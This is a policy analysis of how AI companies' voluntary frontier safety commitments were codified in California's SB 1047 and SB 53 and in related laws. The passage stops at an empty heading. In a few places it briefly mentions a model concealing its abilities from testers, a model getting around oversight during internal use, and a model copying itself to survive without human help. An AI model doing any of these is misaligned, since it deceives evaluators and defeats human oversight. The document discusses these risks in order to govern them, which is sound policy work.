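# How voluntary AI safety commitments became law, and which technical distinctions survived

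## What AI companies promised and how a promise becomes law

A frontier safety policy describes how an AI company tests its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and what the company will do about the results. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. No law required these policies. Each company chose which risks to test for, ran the tests, interpreted the results and kept the right to change its policy.

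Governments have since built on the companies' promises. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted its RAISE Act that December, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. The European Union has a Code of Practice that spells out the general duties in its AI Act, and the US federal government examines some models before release under agreements with the companies. Codification is the step in which lawmakers write an existing voluntary practice into a statute, a regulation or an officially recognised code. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine such texts up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills in the American states failed, while less demanding ones that mirror industry practice became law.

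The company policies make many technical distinctions. OpenAI, for example, planned to rate each model with and without safeguards, and attached different rules to the two ratings. Such distinctions help a company decide whether to release a model. In a statute, however, a prosecutor may have to prove them in court, and companies will lobby over them. Some distinctions still have legal effect, while legislators cut others, in some cases deliberately and with reasons.

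### The White House commitments of July 2023

The earliest joint promises predate all three policies. On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists what they agreed to. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

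The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), contains eight commitments. Signers promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses before major releases (red-teaming), with help from independent experts. They would share information about dangers with governments and each other, and guard the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training; anyone who copies them can run the model.) They would reward outsiders for reporting flaws, make AI-generated sound and images recognisable, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments were to research societal risks and to use AI against problems such as climate change and cancer.

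The July text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, covered only models more powerful than any the industry had released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September text instead covered models more powerful than the signer's own best model, which extended the commitments to companies well behind the leaders. In both versions, the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. None of the eight commitments specified what a company would do if a test found something dangerous.

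### Three company policies

The company policies filled that gap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 1.0* (2023), written with advice from the testing group ARC Evals (now METR), sorts models into AI safety levels, or ASLs, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 is for models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic placed its best model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but the information it gave was either available through a search engine or too unreliable to be of much use. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model.

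OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers four categories of risk, each with four grades: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In the weapons category, a model rates "low" if it is about as useful as textbooks and search engines, "medium" if it gives real help to people who are already experts, "high" if it lets someone who has taken an introductory university course create a known threat, and "critical" if it lets anyone do so. OpenAI would grade each model before and after mitigation, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. It would release only models at "medium" or below after mitigation, and continue developing only those at "high" or below. Security would depend on the grade before mitigation, because someone who steals the weights can get around the company's controls.

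Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set Critical Capability Levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company's announcement, quoted in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, defines such a level as the minimum ability a model needs to play a role in causing severe harm. A critical post, *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, counts seven levels. The first level for autonomy describes a model that can acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind paired the levels with protections against theft of a model's weights and limits on how customers could use the model.

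### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Four days after that announcement, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks of this kind. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set the deadline as the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how mitigations would keep the risk below them, and say what the company would do if a model reached one. In extreme cases, the signers committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Four more companies signed later.

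This was the strongest of the joint promises. But each company would set its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and could change its approach later if it published its reasons.

### One if-then commitment, part by part

The Seoul pledge and the company policies both use if-then commitments. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model crosses a capability threshold (a stated level of dangerous ability), named safeguards will be in place or work will stop. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) recommends that a company or regulator begin by choosing a "tripwire capability", so that models that fall short of it don't need the costly safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-3 rule of 2023 is an example detailed enough to analyze part by part.

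A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it substantially increases the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks that test whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. A model that needs further work to meet either condition still counts as ASL-3 if that work would cost less than 1% of the original training. Anyone with the weights can almost certainly remove a model's trained refusals for less than that, so refusals do not keep a model below the threshold.

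The tests take place every three months and each time "effective compute" grows fourfold. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and effective compute adjusts that total to count better training methods as extra computation. Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning at about one sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger begins. In the worst case, a model falls just short of that point at one test and grows fourfold before the next, which then takes place at about four sixths, or two thirds, of the dangerous level. This margin is reliable only if the company can judge where the danger begins, and Anthropic conceded in the same document that no one can yet put a true upper bound on a model's abilities.

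If testing shows that a model has reached the threshold, Anthropic must put two sets of safeguards in place. Before training continues, it must protect the weights so well that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to steal them and even a state could do so only at significant expense. Before anyone uses the model, inside or outside the company, world-class experts must spend many dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying to get seriously harmful help from it, and must fail. Refusals and monitoring count in this second test, though not in the test for the threshold, because it assesses whether the model can do harm under realistic conditions.

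Training continues if the safeguards are ready. Otherwise, Anthropic pauses training and studies the model. If the model is close to being dangerous, training stays paused until the protections exist. If it is already dangerous, the company locks down the weights, and senior executives decide whether to delete them. Anthropic may also find that the test was too cautious, in which case it writes new tests, updates the policy and resumes training. The policy doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree with that finding.

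OpenAI's framework gives the same power to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, who decides on the advice of an internal safety group. The board may reverse the decision.

Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints part of the board, and the company had to publish the change before acting on it. Anthropic also allowed for loosening the policy substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were racing recklessly ahead. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect in April 2026.

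### How well companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check on the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signers on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

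The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic had 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, which doesn't fit its other numbers.) They scored best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, but that score is inflated because companies that make no such models passed automatically. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

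A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish, and a company has decent reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights. The scores therefore measure what an outsider can verify better than they measure what companies did. Even so, at least one company publicly met each of the weight-security indicators, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more.

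A cruder test of the Seoul commitments is whether the signers published the document they promised. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not done so by November 2025, months after the deadline. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, four developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

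In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the wording of the twelve policies that companies had published. They used 65 criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledge that this is a strict standard for a young field. However, a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

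They also found that most policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the decisions that matter most, including a pause in development. This wording leaves a company free to adapt, but it also makes it very hard to show that the company broke its word. No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that under the voluntary system there was no forum where companies had to justify their safety decisions.

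### Four routes from practice to law

The lightest legal remedy is to require a company to publish its own policy and follow it, as SB 53 does. The company still writes the document, called a frontier AI framework in the statute, but it now faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes much of the law as codifying what the major companies already claimed to do. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. This approach requires little from the state and lets practice change without new legislation. Its weakness, which follows from the verbs that Stelling and colleagues counted, is that a company can leave itself little to violate by promising little. They also consider it legally unclear what a violation would be.

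A government can also recognise a code that spells out a broad duty. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean the large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. Developers of models with this risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives few details about how to do this, so the Code of Practice supplies them, and a company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties. Companies can take part in drafting the code, but they no longer write the whole standard themselves.

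Illinois chose to require outside audits in SB 315, on top of a duty to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that an auditor can hold a company to its own policy, to the law or to the best practice in the industry, and that the meaning of a clean result depends heavily on which standard is used. Vague promises are a problem for audits too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how a reviewer can grade the policy as written, which leaves much to interpretation, or can first translate it into specific controls. For instance, "We restrict access to the weights" might become a list of named staff and a deadline for reviewing that list.

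The strictest way to turn a promise into law is to make a model's release depend on a test or an approval. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying models that posed too high a risk, but the final text left this out. CSIS describes the federal framework for pre-release access, in the June 2026 executive order, as voluntary. But in the same month, the federal government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Companies that know the government can do this may feel pressure to accept a voluntary test.

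### Eight distinctions and three questions

Whichever route a government takes, it has to decide how much vocabulary to carry over from practitioners, meaning the people who build, test, secure or study AI systems. Eight of their distinctions come up repeatedly in the drafting of these laws.

| Distinction | What it separates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability or compute | What a model can do, and how much computation went into training it | Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold is an ability; the EU's 10^25 operations and the American states' 10^26 are amounts of compute |
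| Promising to act or describing an approach | A duty to do something, and a duty to explain how one goes about it | "We will pause training" against "we will publish how we decide whether to pause" |
| Added or existing risk | What a model adds to the danger, and the danger that was there anyway | OpenAI rated weapons advice "low" if a textbook was about as useful |
| Release or internal use | Offering a model to customers, and using it inside the company | Engineers let a new model write code for months before any customer sees it |
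| Behaviour inside or outside a test | What a model does under examination, and what it does at work | A model hides an ability from testers and later uses it |
| Near miss or harm | An event that could have ended badly, and one that did | An intruder reaches the weights and staff lock him out in time; another steals them and uses them in an attack |
| Evaluation or audit | A test of the model, and an outside check on the company | Measuring whether a model can help make a pathogen; checking whether the company ran that test when it should have |
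| Original or derived model | The model a developer trained, and versions that others make from it | A small firm retrains a large model on its own medical data |

Added risk, which researchers usually call marginal risk, is measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the outcome. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the industry's own association, finds that most company policies measure biological danger against "other available resources". If those resources include rival AI models, each new release makes the next one look harmless. Anthropic avoided this problem in 2023 by excluding other companies' language models from the comparison, but a law that copies the phrase without the exclusion would bring the problem back.

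Distinguishing between conduct inside and outside a test creates a similar problem. Almost all the evidence about dangerous abilities comes from tests, and Anthropic warned in the same policy that a future model might detect a test and conceal its abilities. A rule based only on test results would miss such a model, but treating every alarming result as an incident would punish companies for testing rigorously.

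We can tell what became of a distinction in a given law by asking whether the law names it, whether any legal consequence depends on it, and who can revise it.

A law can mention a distinction without attaching any consequence to it. SB 53, for example, mentions outside assessment, but according to CSIS a developer only has to disclose whether it used any. An auditor's findings have no consequence of their own under SB 53, whereas Illinois requires an audit.

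How a threshold can be revised matters because the technology changes faster than legislatures act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, urged lawmakers to provide ways to change a threshold's number and to replace the measure itself. Approaches vary widely. The EU's AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. An abandoned draft of SB 53 would have limited California's attorney general to reporting the problem to the legislature and waiting for a new law. A company can change the threshold in its own policy whenever its board agrees.

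## SB 1047 in California, amended and then vetoed

California tried to turn frontier safety policies into law a year before it enacted SB 53. On 7 February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety and security protocol, follow it, and keep the ability to shut their models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage.

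Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Legislative staff, in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), argued that the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. Over the summer, legislators rewrote nearly every important definition while AI companies, investors, academics and open-source developers criticised the drafts in public. (Open-source developers publish their models for anyone to download and change.)

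The table compares the first draft, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), with the text sent to the governor, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024). Fine-tuning means training a finished model on additional data.

| Term | February text | August text |
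|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10^26 operations, or "similar performance on benchmarks" | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million; or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million |
| Derived model | Any "modified or unmodified copy", however much fine-tuning it has had | An unmodified copy, a copy combined with other software, or a copy fine-tuned with at most 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million |
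| Full shutdown | Stops a model, "including all copies and derivative models" | Stops training, and models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
| Safety determination before training | Can the developer "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability? | None; the developer assesses the trained model before using or releasing it |
| Standard of care | The protocol gives "reasonable assurance" of safety | The developer must "take reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |

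### Amendments that repaired the draft

The February text had two loopholes. Most duties applied only to models that were not derivatives, and an unmodified copy counted as a derivative. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that a developer could copy its own model to other machines and claim to be exempt. The definition of "developer" also excluded computing clusters, so a company might have avoided the law by buying the cluster it trained on. The committee closed both loopholes in June.

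The shutdown duty was a bigger problem for open-source developers. The February text applied it to all computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", without specifying which person. Once a developer has published a model's weights, thousands of strangers may hold copies that the developer cannot shut down. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected that the duty would impede open release. The committee responded by excluding derivatives outside the developer's control, and staff explained that the off switch could be in the hardware instead of the model.

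The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that this limit still covered only derivatives. The firm was right about the wording. Read literally, the shutdown duty extended to original models that the developer no longer controlled, and the August text adds the missing limit. Committee staff had described the duty in June as applying only to models that developers themselves control, so the amendment made the text match its stated purpose. It also meant that a developer could publish a model's weights without breaching the duty, even though the developer could not then shut down the copies.

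The safety determination required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could rule out a hazardous capability. If they could, they certified this under penalty of perjury and were exempt from most other duties. Otherwise, they had to put the protocol, security measures and shutdown capability in place before training. In the spring, the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and changed "require" to "authorize", which made it optional.

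The Chamber of Commerce still called it a "catch-22", because a developer had to train a model to test it but supposedly could not train it without the exemption. This overstated the problem, since a developer could skip the exemption and accept the full duties. But the timing was a flaw, and committee staff also thought it made little sense to exempt some of the largest models entirely. They proposed abolishing the exemption, and Wiener agreed at the June hearing, according to CalMatters. The industry complaint had therefore made the bill stricter, because every covered model now faced the full duties.

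Anthropic (2024) identified another circular rule in a letter on 23 July, which offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. Developers might have been unable to give a model to outside testers until they had tested it. The August text fixed this by exempting use for "training or reasonable evaluation", but it would have required companies to assess a new model before any other use, including internal use such as writing ordinary software.

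Anthropic also objected to requiring companies to describe reproducible tests in a protocol they must finish before training. Training can take months, and a company can't know in advance every test it will run. The August text instead requires developers to record their tests and results before release, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

The exception for existing risk was also revised. In February, a capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. Committee staff pointed out that this might exempt a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since its creator could have used a knife instead. They narrowed the exception to publicly accessible information, but warned that such information might have come from another advanced AI. The August text exempts only information that an ordinary person could reasonably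 find in sources other than covered models and their derivatives. Information available only from the largest rival models therefore doesn't qualify, though information from smaller models still can.

### Amendments that lowered a duty

The February definition of a covered model included models that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, even if they used less computation. By June, amendments had removed this test and added a requirement that a model cost more than $100 million in computing power. Wiener defended the cost threshold as a protection for startups. The amendments made the bill more predictable, because a developer can calculate operations and cost in advance, while the February text relied on "industry best practices" and standards bodies to determine similar performance. But they also excluded any developer that found a more efficient way to build an equally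 capable model.

The cost threshold would also have exempted larger models as computing became cheaper. A model that just meets both thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, costs $1 per 10^18 operations to train. If that price halved, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million.

Andreessen Horowitz predicted that the bill would instead cover more and more startups, because the computation used to train models was growing about fourfold a year. As evidence, the firm cited three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and developers had trained these three from scratch. The firm's stronger point was that many AI startups had raised well over $100 million.

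From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds each year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. Anthropic had asked that the agency be allowed only to raise the main threshold, but the August text would have let the agency raise or lower it. The agency could not have changed the cost thresholds, which would have changed only with inflation.

A less conspicuous amendment changed how the bill treated safeguards. The February text counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly discounted refusals that someone could remove. The committee replaced "hazardous capability" with the risk of causing critical harm, mainly to simplify the language, and the August text allowed tests to take safeguards into account "as appropriate". A model with dangerous capabilities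 but strong safeguards could therefore pass, although the developer still had to explain how it tested for the effects of later modifications.

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" affected every covered developer. "Reasonable assurance" required a developer to have grounds for confidence that its model was safe. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the bill defined the term only as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty". "Reasonable care" concerns conduct, as in ordinary negligence law, so a developer that takes sensible precautions complies even if it can't be confident that its model is safe.

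Anthropic based its objection on experience with its own policy. Its leaders had spent months drafting it, and the policy's first use in a product launch still revealed many ambiguities. The company saw a substantial risk that the state would be wrong about which precautions work, and argued that the state shouldn't penalise companies over the content of their protocols before any harm had occurred. It wanted courts to consider a protocol's quality after a catastrophe, when deciding whether the developer had exercised reasonable care.

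Legislators adopted much of this proposal. Under the August text, a court would consider how good a developer's protocol was, whether the developer followed it, and whether it was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of similar developers. That last standard is easy to meet if the other developers' policies are all as weak as most of those Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025.

Enforcement became weaker too. The February text allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation of any kind. The August text based the fine on computing cost alone and required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the maximum first fine would have been $10 million. The 15 August amendments also removed the perjury penalty and a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division (Los Angeles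 Times, *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024). Anthropic had asked for both removals, and Wiener acknowledged that the amendments took its concerns into account.

Anthropic did not get every change it wanted. The amended bill still required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, not the 15 days Anthropic had proposed, and still required cloud companies to check the identity of large customers. It also still allowed the attorney general to seek a court order before any harm occurred. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill halfway between the original and its own version. It wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but that it was not certain of this.

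Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and appeased a few leading companies while ignoring academics and open-source developers. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited legislators with adding flexibility and clarity but still found "substantial problems" in the bill's design.

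### Who is responsible for a fine-tuned model

Much of the open-source dispute was about who is responsible for what other people do with a published model. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the user who intends harm should be liable, because a developer cannot foresee or block every use. Anthropic replied that a court would not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's plans, because the maker can't prevent them, but a developer can train an AI model to refuse. This argument is weaker for open models, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The developer of an open model does control whether to publish it, and the bill's supporters wanted that decision to carry a duty of care.

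Enough fine-tuning changes a model so much that it is no longer fair to hold the original developer responsible. The February text didn't specify how much was enough. By early June, the bill set the threshold at 25% of the computation used to train the original model. Fine-tuners can't calculate that threshold if the original figure is undisclosed, so the draft also required developers to help others work out whether they had crossed it. The committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, which fine-tuners can count for themselves. The two thresholds are close for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but for one trained with 10^27, the new threshold is only 3% of the original computation. Responsibility for the largest models would therefore have passed to fine-tuners after much less fine-tuning.

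Committee staff doubted their own threshold for fine-tuning, under which the bill would have held the original developer responsible for fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original computation. OpenAI had reported that its models begin to behave differently after fine-tuning on just 50 to 100 examples, which staff estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data, which was 13 trillion tokens according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. Staff wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety over such a range. They kept the threshold and relied on the power to update it from 2027.

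Anthropic proposed a cost threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, to spare smaller companies. Legislators adopted the $10 million figure but not the percentage. They also added the $10 million condition to the definition of a derivative, which created a gap.

Suppose a company publishes a covered model, and a private university fine-tunes it on medical papers for $200,000. Under the February text, the university's version is a derivative model. Unless the company has made a positive safety determination, it must take reasonable steps before release to prevent anyone from using its model, or a derivative, to cause critical harm. This duty applies however much the university changes the model. The university's own duties are less clear. "Developer" includes anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, but excludes end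 users and people who build applications on other people's models. The university would avoid the main duties before training and release, but it might have to report safety incidents.

Under the August text, the university is not a developer, because its fine-tuning is far below both thresholds. The June draft had already limited "developer" to those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one past a threshold, but Andreessen Horowitz warned in August that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law.

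Under a literal reading, however, the university's version isn't a derivative either, because the fine-tuning did not cost more than $10 million. The company's explicit duties for derivatives therefore don't cover it. The company must still take reasonable care that its original model does not "materially enable" a critical harm, and must test for the risks of later modification. A court might hold the company responsible under those duties, or treat the gap as a drafting mistake.

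If the university spends $12 million on 1.2 × 10^25 operations, its version is a derivative, and the company must take reasonable care to prevent that version from causing critical harm. If the university spends $40 million on 4 × 10^25 operations, it becomes the developer of a new covered model and needs its own protocol, shutdown capability and yearly audit. A public university would probably be exempt from these requirements, because both texts limit "person", and therefore "developer", to nongovernmental bodies.

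### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did not act. He objected mainly to using a model's size and cost to decide who must comply. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote, and a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

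Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, yet imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions. The Chamber of Commerce had similarly criticised the bill in June for regulating the technology instead of its high-risk applications. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

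Supporters doubted that rules about use could work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if developers may build dangerous systems unsafely, nobody can later enforce limits on what users, or the systems themselves, do. The argument is strongest for the harms in the bill. A rule based on the setting, such as a hospital or a bank, would not cover someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen. Wiener responded that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported.

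Newsom described the bill's treatment of small models correctly. The state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but a newly trained model that cost $5 million would still have been exempt under the cost threshold. The February version's test of similar performance would have covered some cheaper models, but probably not the specialised ones that worried him, since a model that is excellent at designing proteins may do poorly on general benchmarks. Extending the law to such models would also have required testing the work of startups and universities, which the cost threshold was meant to protect. Newsom did not explain how he would avoid that burden, and in the same passage he warned against curtailing innovation.

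Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models. In 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes as "much narrower than its predecessor".

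## SB 53 in California, which made company safety policies a legal duty

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, builds on what the largest AI companies were already doing. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that the major developers had made frontier AI frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes the bill as codifying voluntary commitments and links to the ones that companies made in Seoul.

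At first, the bill covered only whistleblower protections at AI companies and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0. Wiener added the duty to publish safety policies in July, three weeks after Newsom's working group finished its report.

### The working group and its advice

Three people led the group: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Scholars from their institutions wrote the report. The practitioners among them were researchers who study AI systems, such as the computer scientists Percy Liang and Dawn Song. None of the writers or outside reviewers listed an AI company as their affiliation, but companies could comment on a draft. The group received over 60 responses, at least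 a quarter of them from industry.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies disclose what they know about their models and outsiders check it. They did not endorse any bill. Disclosure was patchy at the time, with major developers averaging 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about mitigations on a 2024 transparency index.

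The group considered outside risk assessment essential. It wanted legal protection for independent researchers, because companies' terms of service often let them ban or sue people who test their models without permission. It suggested protecting employees who report dangerous conduct, even legal conduct such as releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy. It advised starting incident reporting with a narrow list of harms and expanding it as evidence came in.

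SB 53 follows much of this advice, but it does not protect independent researchers and it departs from the advice on company size. The group thought training compute was too crude to use alone, but it also generally advised against thresholds based on a developer's size, since small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, cites the group's criticism of compute as the reason for adding a revenue threshold, which is a measure of developer size. The group had accepted, however, that a size threshold makes sense if the aim is to spare startups, as the committee's was. Committee staff took the initial figure, $100 million a year, from a proposal Anthropic had published in July, and legislators later raised it to $500 million.

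### Ten topics and no required answers

Most of the Act's duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies above both the revenue threshold and the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Each must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework;
2. defining thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
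3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new public report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
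9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The list closely resembles the contents of existing company policies, but the Act does not set a level of danger for any threshold or name any safeguard. A second committee analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could apparently address the fifth topic, for example, by writing that it uses no third parties.

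The framework has legal force because a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish it. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the developer does not comply with its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

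Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large frontier developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. System cards, the technical reports that companies already publish with new models, can serve as transparency reports. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

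Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements. But the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so the Act sets no fine for smaller ones that ignore these duties.

A company can change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the wording seems to let the company act on it before publishing it. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter, since the company promised to publish changes before acting on them. If a company puts that promise in its framework, the law requires the company to keep it.

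### Following one commitment through the Act

In early 2025, Anthropic required its ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. That May, as Bommasani and colleagues recount, it added the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A large frontier developer could make a similar commitment in its framework, promising to test each model before release and to withhold any that reaches the threshold until the safeguards are ready.

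SB 53 lets the company decide where to set this threshold. The company could instead choose a level at which a model helps only trained biologists, or one at which a model can design a new pathogen unaided. It must describe how it defines its thresholds, but the attorney general would struggle to show that a badly chosen one violates the Act.

Once the company publishes its framework, its promise to test is binding. Releasing a model without testing it violates the framework, even if no harm follows. The company must also publish a summary of the test results, and a misleading summary would be a separate violation.

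If the model reaches the threshold, the company must keep its promise to withhold it until the safeguards are ready, though it does not have to alert the state. But if the framework said only that the company "may consider" further safeguards, releasing the model without them would probably break no rule.

The company's safeguards might also be months from ready when a rival is about to release a similar model. The company could raise the threshold, release its own model, and publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days. The Act does not specify when a change takes effect, so the attorney general might argue that the old version still applied on the day of release because it was the one the public could read. The justification must not be materially misleading, but nobody has the power to reject it as weak.

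### What legislators removed between July and September

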